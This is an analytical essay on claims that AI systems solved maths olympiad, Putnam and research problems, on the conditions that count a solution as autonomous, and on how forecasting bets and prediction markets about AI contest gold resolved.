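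In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues checked the proof and published a shorter version. They trace its main ideas to earlier work in number theory but treat the disproof as new. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's claim seven months earlier, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated yes".

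Alon and colleagues state that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* similarly reports that OpenAI researchers gave the model the conjecture "and walked away". Outsiders could check the proof more thoroughly than this account of how it was produced. But unlike in October 2025, the claim is specific and experts in the subject reviewed the result.

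### When do people steer the search?

People can steer a search without giving a mathematical hint, for example by allowing more time on a problem where the AI failed. Joseph Myers asked the Numina team about this on 20 January 2026, the day it announced that its agent had solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam. He had noticed that the team's paper reported larger budgets for some problems and a special mechanism for A5, in which a separate agent handled the main lemma.

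Myers distinguished three situations. In the first, the developers freeze the system and its settings before the exam, and the AI makes every later choice about budgets and methods. In the second, people choose settings after seeing the problems but run the system only once. In the third, people look at failed attempts, revise the settings and try again. Myers considered a result from the first a genuine AI solution. The third seemed to him much more like a collaboration between people and AI, whether or not the people already knew how to solve the problems. He didn't classify the second.

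The reason for this is similar to the reason for testing a model on unseen problems. If a team tries ten settings and reports the successful one, it has learned something about the problem from the nine failures and passed that on to the system through the settings, even if nobody typed any mathematics. With a single run, the team can still adapt the system to the problem, but it doesn't learn from failed attempts.

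A frozen system can still adapt a great deal without human help. Google fixed AlphaProof's settings before the 2024 IMO, and the system then trained itself on variants of each hard problem. Under Myers's distinction, that training would count as the AI's own work, but the human translations of the problems into Lean would not.

Junqi Liu answered for the Numina team the next day. He said the team had calculated the budgets after the agent finished its proofs. He said that people had not been involved in the proof process on A5, and that the agent had separated the lemma and created a new Lean file for it on its own. He also said the team had published its prompts.

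If the budgets describe money already spent, they aren't evidence that people gave the agent more time on the hard problems. The paper says the team allocated a default budget to each problem and assigned more to A5 and B6, which is closer to what Myers had assumed. It also says the amounts reflect relative effort rather than exact accounting, which fits Liu's answer.

His answer about A5 is harder to reconcile with the paper. Liu and colleagues write that the model repeatedly got stuck on the lemma "in several previous experiments". They suspected that it had accumulated too much text and "therefore" began using a separate agent. This sounds as if people diagnosed a failure and changed the method. Both accounts could be true if the team made separate agents available after the failures and the main agent then chose when to use one. The published prompts can show what instructions the agent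 received, but not how many earlier versions failed.

Liu also doesn't say in the reply whether the team had frozen the system before the exam. The version that solved A5 can't have been frozen by then, because it used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a few days after the exam. The team also used B4 to choose between two ways of writing informal proofs. This isn't improper in research on agent frameworks, but the A5 result looks closest to Myers's case of repeated revision, and it is unclear how many settings the team tried for the other eleven problems.

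Other developers have rarely answered Myers's question in full. For example, Logical Intelligence reported changing its system between runs on PutnamBench, but a list of changes doesn't show which failures prompted them. A developer could answer much of the question by publishing a dated copy of the system before the exam and, afterwards, a log of every run.

### The main contest claims

The table applies the five conditions for an autonomous solution to the main claims from 2024 to 2026. It uses the running times developers reported. "Complete proofs" refers only to the problems a system claimed to have solved. A public Lean proof counts as independently graded because anyone can recheck it, although someone still has to confirm that its formal statement matches the exam question.

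None of the claims clearly meets all five conditions. Gemini Deep Think's 2025 result comes closest, and the only doubt is whether it had human help. No system has been confirmed to meet the condition on human help, mainly because outsiders don't know how many attempts the developers made or what they changed between attempts.

| Claim | Unseen problems | Students' time limit | No human help | Complete proofs | Independent grading |
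|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, IMO 2024: 28 points | Met: settings frozen beforehand | Not met: up to three days per problem | Not met: people translated the problems | Met for four problems | Met: Gowers and Myers |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO 2025: 35 points | Met: new problems, no internet | Met: contest limit | Unknown: general hints, undisclosed number of attempts | Met for five problems | Met: IMO coordinators |
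| OpenAI's experimental model, IMO 2025: 35 points | Met: new problems, no internet | Met: contest limit | Unknown: undisclosed number of attempts | Met for five problems | Not met: OpenAI recruited the graders |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, Putnam 2024: 118 points | Unknown: problems public for almost a year | Not met: no comparable limit | Unknown: only DeepSeek's account | Met for 11 problems | Unknown: unnamed experts |
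| DeepSeekMath-V2 framework with a newer model, Putnam 2025: 103 points | Met: MathArena used a new exam | Not met: no comparable limit | Unknown: unclear how the runs were set up | Met for most problems | Met: official Putnam graders |
| AxiomProver, Putnam 2025: 8 problems on exam day | Met: received problems after each session began | Not met for all eight: probably for five | Unknown: unclear who wrote the Lean statements | Met: Lean proofs | Met: public Lean files |
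| Seed-Prover 1.5, Putnam 2025: 11 problems | Unknown: announced after solutions were online | Not met: up to nine hours per problem | Unknown: unclear when ByteDance fixed the settings | Met: Lean proofs | Met: public Lean files |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Putnam 2025: 12 problems | Unknown: web search off, but solutions already online | Not met: up to 34 hours per problem | Unknown: conflicting accounts of A5 | Met: Lean proofs | Met: public Lean files |
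| LEAP prover, Putnam 2025: 12 problems | Unknown: published six months after the exam | Met if run in parallel: at most 122 minutes per problem | Unknown: unclear when Google fixed the settings | Met: Lean proofs | Met: public Lean files |
| Celia and dots-note-3.0, IMO 2026: 42 points each | Unknown: new problems, but unclear web access | Unknown: limit of unreported length | Unknown: only Xiaohongshu's account of the rules | Unknown: only the companies' statements | Unknown: no public confirmation from the IMO |

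## Does success in contests carry over to research problems?

Even a claim that met all five conditions would show only that an AI can solve contest problems. The people who set a contest problem have already solved it, usually in a page or two and with methods a strong student could know. A research problem may need new definitions or a very long solution, and the statement to be proved may be false.

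The Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* describes research as finding a good question, developing a framework for it and then solving it. Contests test almost only the last step. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist quoted in the article, wanted to challenge the idea that mathematics "has been solved" because a language model did well on olympiad problems. He and ten other mathematicians set up First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

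### First Proof

For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers chose ten problems from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages at most. They posted the problems and kept the proofs encrypted for eight days. When the organisers tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

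OpenAI tried the problems with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the proofs were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the number fell to five after experts found an error in a proof OpenAI had been confident about. Five is OpenAI's own estimate, because the organisers didn't grade the proofs. Staff had also sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine an argument.

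The second batch was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe ten new problems from outside contributors, with proofs of up to eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, without human input, and allowed 24 hours for all ten problems. They tested four systems:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from OpenAI.
- ProofCouncil, an agent framework from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, built mainly on the same OpenAI model.
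- The UCLA Moonshot Harness, also built on that model.
- Momus, a Princeton framework built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Technical faults corrupted part of its run.

Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions, two or three to each. They rated each solution as a mathematics journal would: essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone having to check the correction.

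Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil did best, solving six or seven, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because some solutions were on the border between needing minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200, compared with $117 for ChatGPT.

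These scores don't apply to research problems in general. The organisers first tried the candidate problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes each and kept ten that none of the models had solved, so the set left out problems that were already easy for AI. It also left out anything with a long proof, which includes much of the most important work in mathematics.

### What the referees saw

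Problem 3 starts as a contest-style problem but leads into research. Some nonnegative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. For which values of p is the probability that the included weights total at least p always at least p, for every choice of weights?

Two small examples rule out most of the larger values. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches p only if both are included. The chance of that is p², which is less than p. With three weights of 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must be included, and the chance exceeds p by

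3p² − 2p³ − p = −p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

which is negative. A good contestant could find both examples.

Smaller values of p are much harder. The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3 but have proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Their main idea was to connect the question with an almost 40-year-old conjecture about how many subsets of a list of numbers must have a nonnegative sum. ProofCouncil missed this connection, which the setters valued most, but it found the counterexamples and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for positive whole numbers k. It also added a family that appears to be new, p = 2/k for k ≥ 6. The referees still passed the solution with minor revisions.

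Problem 2 gives the clearest evidence of how the systems work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a strip of paper 1 unit wide must be longer than √3 to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist, without passing through itself. Problem 2 was to prove the same bound for surfaces made of flat triangles that may stretch in certain ways. Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

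Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil reused his terms and the labels in his diagrams without citing him. Recognising that an old proof can be adapted is a research skill, but this success is little evidence of whether the systems could have found the original argument.

Some solutions were borrowed, but one system solved Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, with a new approach that impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work as a postdoc.

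Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the AI solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments". The judges of the 2025 US olympiad had found the same fault.

### The third batch

Results improved again in October. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems, up from seven in June, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, up from five for OpenAI's model in June. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The gain of two isn't an exact measure of progress because the problems were different, but the new ones may have been harder, since the organisers now accepted human proofs of up to 12 pages.

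The scoring now penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no solution. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered. Citations were still a weakness, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

The organisers also tested Kimi K3, an open model, in an agent framework called Humanize. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Yet Kimi K3 was among the models that had scored 42 in Deedy Das's unofficial test on the 2026 IMO problems.

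### FrontierMath and open Erdős problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark has harder problems than the Putnam, but only the final answers are graded. In a 2025 competition at MIT, eight teams of strong students and specialists had four and a half hours to answer 23 of its questions. Epoch AI reports that the average team solved 19% and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. It cautions that FrontierMath questions don't directly represent research.

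Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected FrontierMath in June because 42% of its problems contained errors. On a final-answer benchmark, an error in the answer key can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong.

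The correction makes the two scores less comparable but can't explain the rise. Even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and every one had cost the best 2025 model a correct answer, its true score would still have been below 50%. However, a high score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could prove its answers, and the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

Epoch AI also has a set of 68 Erdős problems that were still open. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, within the fixed budget. Open problems are a biased sample, since people and earlier AI systems have already solved many of the easier problems, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. Even so, the gap between 97.6% and 3% shows that a nearly perfect score on problems with known answers is a poor predictor of a model's chances on an open one.

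### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's most important claim about an open problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems of the Clay Mathematics Institute. For a fluid of constant density, they can be written as

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. The question is whether the velocity of a smooth flow can become infinite in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can.

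The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and gets longer as its core shrinks. Almost any flow satisfies the equation if one defines f as the force needed to balance it. The hard part is to keep f smooth while the velocity becomes infinite. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the other terms grow very large in OpenAI's construction but cancel, so the force stays smooth.

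The Clay Institute accepts a correct proof of any one of four statements, A to D, as an answer to its prize question. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which allow an outside force. The new proof doesn't settle A or B, in which flows without such a force always stay smooth.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after rumours that two of the Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. As many as 10,000 agents ran at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. The proof took 88 hours and its Lean version another 17. This effort is hardly comparable to a Putnam session, in which a student has three hours to solve six problems.

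The Lean check makes a hidden gap in the formal argument unlikely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says the check gave mathematicians confidence, but it includes the caveat "if the result holds up". TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reports that no independent verdict had appeared when OpenAI announced the result. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers awarding a prize, and OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

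How independently the model found the proof is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI began only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful, because it suggests that the problem is within reach.

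### The 722 manuscripts

The manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are better evidence of breadth. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI says it turned to such problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, or the equivalent.

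If each group solved one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be quite different, because a group can contain several results and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the problems its model failed on. OpenAI also says nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model.

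About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Its count of 719 excludes the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected other papers because errors invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

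Outside mathematicians have confirmed little so far. Engadget says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because a panel could hardly have refereed hundreds of papers before the release. On 22 October, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still described two of the best-known results, on the Kakeya conjecture, as "claimed proofs".

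Checking will be slow partly because many of the papers are hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

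### Did contest scores predict this?

The argument that contest success predicts research success starts with OpenAI's gold-level IMO score in July 2025. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). If general training produced the score, more of it could be expected to help with research too. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture came ten months after the IMO result, and by October 2026 public systems were solving most of First Proof's problems.

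Hairer's scepticism looks weaker than it did in February 2026, when he found it hard to believe that models of the current type would suddenly produce "genuinely new insights". That view is hard to reconcile with the unit distance disproof, which experts checked and accepted as new, or with the novel solution to Problem 5.

The best evidence that research and contests take separate skills comes from Kimi K3. If Das's test was sound, Kimi K3 matched the leading models on the 2026 IMO and then solved none of the First Proof problems, while GPT-6 Astra solved seven. However, nobody has said who marked Das's test, and the Humanize framework may have suited First Proof badly. Still, the result fits with February's, when a public version of Deep Think struggled with the first batch of First Proof problems months after a specially trained version had reached gold level at the IMO.

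The two views are easier to reconcile if contest and research scores have a common cause. Better general reasoning and longer searches improve both, so rising contest scores were a reasonable early sign of progress in research. Contest scores are much less useful for comparing models, because a developer can raise them with training that helps little elsewhere. AlphaGeometry 2 is an extreme case, since its formal language covers only olympiad-style geometry. And if two models both get full marks at the IMO, their scores can't show which is better.

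Contest scores predicted progress on problems that somebody had already stated. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can find interesting conjectures or useful definitions. OpenAI's manuscripts may contain some evidence. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in them were so specific that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, Buzzard's count of seven relevant papers in thirty is an early and very rough measure of how well an AI chooses its questions.

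## How did the bets and prediction markets turn out?

People were betting on AI contest scores years before anyone could check whether those scores predicted success in research. In the best-known bet, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than Christiano did, and Christiano has conceded. The questions about the Putnam are harder to settle because their rules on time limits, tools and graders differ.

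### One bit against an eighth of a bit

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions on which they clearly disagreed, and IMO gold was one of the few they found. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) defines the event as an AI built before the contest getting a gold-medal score, within the students' time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years, but Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for that.

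They weren't betting money. The winner would gain "epistemic credit", meaning that other people should trust his forecasts a little more. To calculate it, one starts with equal trust in both forecasters and multiplies each one's share by the probability he gave to what happened. If the answer was yes, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

If the answer was no, Christiano would gain

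log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. In points, if each started with 1,000, a yes would leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, while a no would leave them with 955 and 1,045. Yudkowsky was therefore risking 45 points to win 333.

These terms were fair to both. By their respective estimates, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and Christiano about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1).

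Christiano first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight as a forecaster. He moved the claim to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question. The reader would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by only 5% if the question resolved yes, and Christiano's by half a percent if it resolved no. Christiano also encouraged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he wanted more credit. Yudkowsky didn't, but another reader publicly chose 30%, which would have earned 1.9 bits against Christiano's 8%.

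### Did the AI have to exist before the contest?

Manifold, a website where people trade play money on forecasts, had a question about the bet called *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A price of 45 there means a 45% chance of yes. The question would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to guess what the two would accept. Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

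The difference mattered because solutions to IMO problems appear online almost immediately. One trader argued in the question's comments that models available in December 2025 would certainly have seen the July problems, and that a company couldn't reliably filter them out of its training data. "Built before the contest" was also vague, since a company keeps training a model long after the first version exists. Another trader thought a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count if the developer could confirm that the model had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge only on the 2025 contest.

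Christiano published detailed rules before that contest. An AI could write its proofs in Lean or in ordinary language, and people could translate the problems for it, provided the translation didn't make them easier. The AI had four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Only complete solutions counted, and the developer could grade them itself if its grading looked defensible. The developer couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, although the AI could generate many candidate proofs and choose among them. If the developer made its attempt within a week of the contest and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failure, Christiano would give it the benefit of the doubt.

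Under these rules, Google's 2024 score would have been 7 points instead of 28. Christiano would have accepted the human translations into Lean, but AlphaProof took days to solve each of its three problems, so only the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds, would have counted.

The 2025 results fit the rules much better. Google and OpenAI each reported five complete solutions within the time limits, which gave them exactly the 35 points needed for gold with no partial credit. Axios and others pointed out that OpenAI had recruited its own graders, but the rules allowed that. Neither company said how many attempts it had made, but both announced within a week, so Christiano's benefit of the doubt applied.

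One reader of the 2022 post wrote that OpenAI's announcement didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. According to a later comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the Manifold question resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky had told traders that he expected to work out with Christiano how the bet had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. He doesn't seem to have published his own verdict, but it probably would have been the same, because his wording was looser than Christiano's.

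### What Christiano got right

Christiano's 4% forecast needed a rule for choosing the hardest problem in advance. He chose problem 6 by default, but would use problem 3 if problem 6 was in geometry, or if problem 6 was in algebra and problem 3 was in combinatorics.

In 2024 the rule selected problem 3 because it was in combinatorics and problem 6 was in algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. If the rule had selected problem 6, AlphaProof would have met the condition apart from the time limit. In 2025 the rule selected problem 6, which neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved, so the answer for the hardest problem was no.

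Some readers in 2022 thought Christiano had the two probabilities in the wrong order, because a problem that is hard for students can be easy for a program. One of them pointed out that an automatic method for sums of squares could prove problem 3 of 2005 in a single line. These readers could reasonably expect an AI to solve the hardest problem before any AI reached gold.

Another reader, who had served on the jury of a similar contest in Romania, thought gold was by far the easier target. His example was the 2015 IMO, where the five easiest problems all suited specialised programs, so an AI might score 35 without coming close to solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The 2025 result was very similar, with five problems solved and a combinatorics problem left unsolved, but the AI systems were general language models writing in English rather than the specialised programs in his example.

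Christiano had also expected that an AI might reach gold in a year with convenient problems. In his comments on the Manifold question, he says his main worry was a traditional theorem prover getting gold in a year when 28 points were enough. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. Epoch AI showed that the first five problems of 2025 were no harder than ones AI had already solved, so the set of problems did help. But gold required 35 points that year, and the systems that reached it weren't traditional provers. Christiano predicted the weakness in combinatorics better than the speed at which language models would learn to write proofs.

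He had said in advance how losing would change his views. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very rapid takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. He also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet is better evidence about the speed of progress in mathematics than about the two men's wider disagreement.

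### Other verdicts on the same gold

Other questions about the 2025 IMO had different rules. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, also on Manifold, had resolved to yes for mathematics by 22 July 2025, although no AI had received a medal. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had clearer rules than either. The AI had to keep to the students' time limits without internet access, and a reliable publication had to report the result within a month of the contest, a deadline meant to make contamination unlikely. Traders put the chance at 52% before the result, and both companies announced their results well within the month.

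Traders thought a model published before the contest was much less likely to reach gold, and priced *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* at 6%. Google's and OpenAI's systems didn't qualify, because neither company had released or described them beforehand. The question also counted equivalent performance achieved after the problems came out, so the best argument for resolving it yes was Huang and Yang's claim to have solved five problems with the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the hints in their prompts would have made that argument doubtful.

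Traders in a real-money market bet heavily on no on an apparently identical question. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* had 929 traders and a volume of about $1 million, and it lists trades at 0.1 cents for a yes share and 99.9 cents for a no share, each of which would pay a dollar if correct. Its title and first sentence are about an AI winning gold, but its rules named two sources for the outcome, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-source before the first day of the contest, and neither Google nor OpenAI had met that requirement. Yudkowsky had noticed the requirement in 2021, called it a foolish real-world obstacle, and based his own forecast on technical capability instead.

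A question on Metaculus also required an open-source AI. It was still open in June 2026, when the median forecast for gold was 17 October 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score*. That date alone could easily be misread to mean that no AI had yet reached gold.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of a single yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

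(p − o)²,

where p is the probability given to yes, and o is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On IMO gold, Christiano scored (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky scored (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706.

| Forecast | Probability of yes | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano on gold | 8% | yes | 0.846 |
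| Yudkowsky on gold | 16% | yes | 0.706 |
| Manifold on gold, early 2022 | 40% | yes | 0.360 |
| Manifold on gold, 12 July 2025 | 45% | yes | 0.303 |
| Christiano on the hardest problem | 4% | no | 0.002 |

Yudkowsky's score is better than Christiano's but still poor, because he too thought gold unlikely. Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament, who gave a similar event a 2.3% chance, would have scored 0.955. But a single forecast is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

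The Manifold figures are more surprising. The early price comes from a trader who reported pushing it from 58% to 40% by buying "no" shares, which he considered a bargain. Even after his purchase, the price was far closer to the outcome than the figures given by the two men whose bet the market was about. More than three years later, days before the contest, the price was only five points higher.

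The price rose after Google's silver-level result in July 2024 and reached about 85% by early 2025. Language models then did poorly on the 2025 US olympiad, which gave traders a reason for doubt, and by 12 July the price was back at 45%. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also notes that traders thought gold was unlikely that year.

Traders were probably wrong partly because they relied on public models. The systems that reached gold were unreleased, so their developers knew far more about them than most traders could. Like the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, traders may also have doubted that any company would publish a result in time. Such doubts mattered more for the Putnam because the exam is held only a few weeks before the end of the year.

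### Putnam prices that contradict each other

In September 2024, Manifold traders gave an AI a 12% chance of a perfect Putnam score before 2026, 45% before 2028 and 43% before 2030. The last two prices are inconsistent, since any perfect score before 2028 would also count as one before 2030. The prices come from a list of related questions beside *By 2028, AI can perform as well as the best human entrants*, a question whose wording comes from the AI Impacts surveys.

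The same list contains another contradiction. Traders gave a 28% chance to an AI performing as well as the best human entrants by 2028, but 45% to a perfect score. A perfect score of 120 would at least match the best human entrants, so the first probability should be at least as high as the second.

In principle, a trader could profit from the first contradiction by buying a yes share for 2030 at 43 and a no share for 2028 at 55. The pair costs 98 and always pays at least 100. If an AI gets a perfect score before 2028, the yes share pays 100. If none does, the no share pays 100, and the yes share pays another 100 if an AI succeeds in 2028 or 2029.

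A gain of 2 on 98 is small for a wait of up to three years and four months, about 0.6% a year over the full period. Traders on the IMO question had complained about this in 2022. Money held in a long-running question can't be used on others that resolve sooner, so correcting a slightly wrong price may not be worthwhile.

Thin trading makes it even less worthwhile, because a small purchase can move the price. On sites like Manifold, a formula sets the price instead of a human seller. In a simple version, a pool holds Y yes shares and N no shares, the price of yes is N / (Y + N), and each trade keeps Y × N constant. Suppose the 2030 pool has 114 yes shares and 86 no shares, for a price of 43%. Someone who spends 5 units of play money gets about 11 yes shares and raises the price to nearly 46%. If the 2028 pool is about the same size, another 6 units buy about 11 no shares. The trader has then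 paid 11 units for shares guaranteed to pay slightly less than 11.

The Putnam questions attracted few traders. In July 2025 the one for 2026 had 50, compared with about 2,900 for the main IMO question. A version of *Will an AI be capable of achieving a perfect score* for 2027 had three, so its price of 37% reflects hardly anyone's opinion. By autumn 2025 the contradiction between the 2028 and 2030 questions had disappeared, since both stood at 81%. Taken literally, those prices leave no chance of a first perfect score in 2028 or 2029, which is hard to believe.

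### A perfect score before 2026

The forecast probability of a perfect AI score before 2026 rose from 12% in September 2024 to 22% in July 2025, then fell to 6% by 16 December, ten days after the exam. The question's rules required an AI to solve all twelve problems within the students' time limit, on a real exam or a representative set of problems it hadn't already solved. It could not use external computers, get help from other AI systems or have access to solutions. The evidence could be the solutions themselves, a recording of the attempt or confirmation by expert mathematicians.

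The time limit alone rules out AxiomProver, which had solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of exam day, according to Axiom. Even if the rules were read to let the system work on all the problems in parallel and spend the full six hours of the exam on each, it would still have missed two. A5 took 518 minutes and B6 took 494, according to the running times in Axiom Math's repository.

The systems that wrote in ordinary language fail for the simpler reason that none scored a perfect 120. Nomos 1 scored 87 and the DeepSeekMath-V2 framework 103, and DeepSeekMath-V2 had earlier scored 118 on the 2024 exam. Numina-Lean-Agent did solve all twelve problems of the 2025 exam, but its developers announced this on 20 January 2026, and it spent up to 34 hours on a problem. The right answer under the published rules is therefore no.

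One trader in the December discussion doubted that a qualifying result could appear in time. Official scores usually come out in February or March, and the trader expected AI companies to wait until then to avoid taking attention away from the students. Axiom and Nous Research didn't wait, but the question's deadline was still a weakness, because an AI could have written a perfect paper on 6 December without convincing evidence of it appearing by the end of the month.

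The rule on outside tools didn't affect the answer for 2025, but it could decide the same question for 2028. Google's LEAP prover, whose twelve solutions came out in June 2026, meets the time limit if it works on each session's problems in parallel. The question's author can't have meant to ban all computing equipment, since an AI is a program on a computer, so whether LEAP used external equipment depends on what counts as the AI system. Lean is part of the system if that includes the whole agent framework. If the system is only the language model, Lean is an outside tool that no student may use, and the result fails.

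Contamination is another obstacle for the LEAP prover, because the rules forbid access to solutions. A trader had already asked whether training on past Putnam problems would count as access, since almost any AI has been trained on them. Training on old exams seems acceptable, as students practise on them too, but the exam used for the test has to be new to the system.

### A top-100 score and the choice of graders

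Traders were far more confident that an AI would score in the Putnam's top 100. In mid-December 2025, the market *Putnam Top 100 #2* stood at 86% to 87%. To qualify, an AI had to score at least as high as the student in 100th place. That score was at most 80, since 80 points were enough for 19th place.

The question had no time limit, but all the training data had to predate the exam. The graders had to be current or former official Putnam graders, or mathematicians currently active in competitive mathematics. By the rules' own examples, the coach of a university team would qualify, but a software engineer who had done well on the Putnam five years earlier would not.

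The table applies both questions to the main results on the December 2025 exam.

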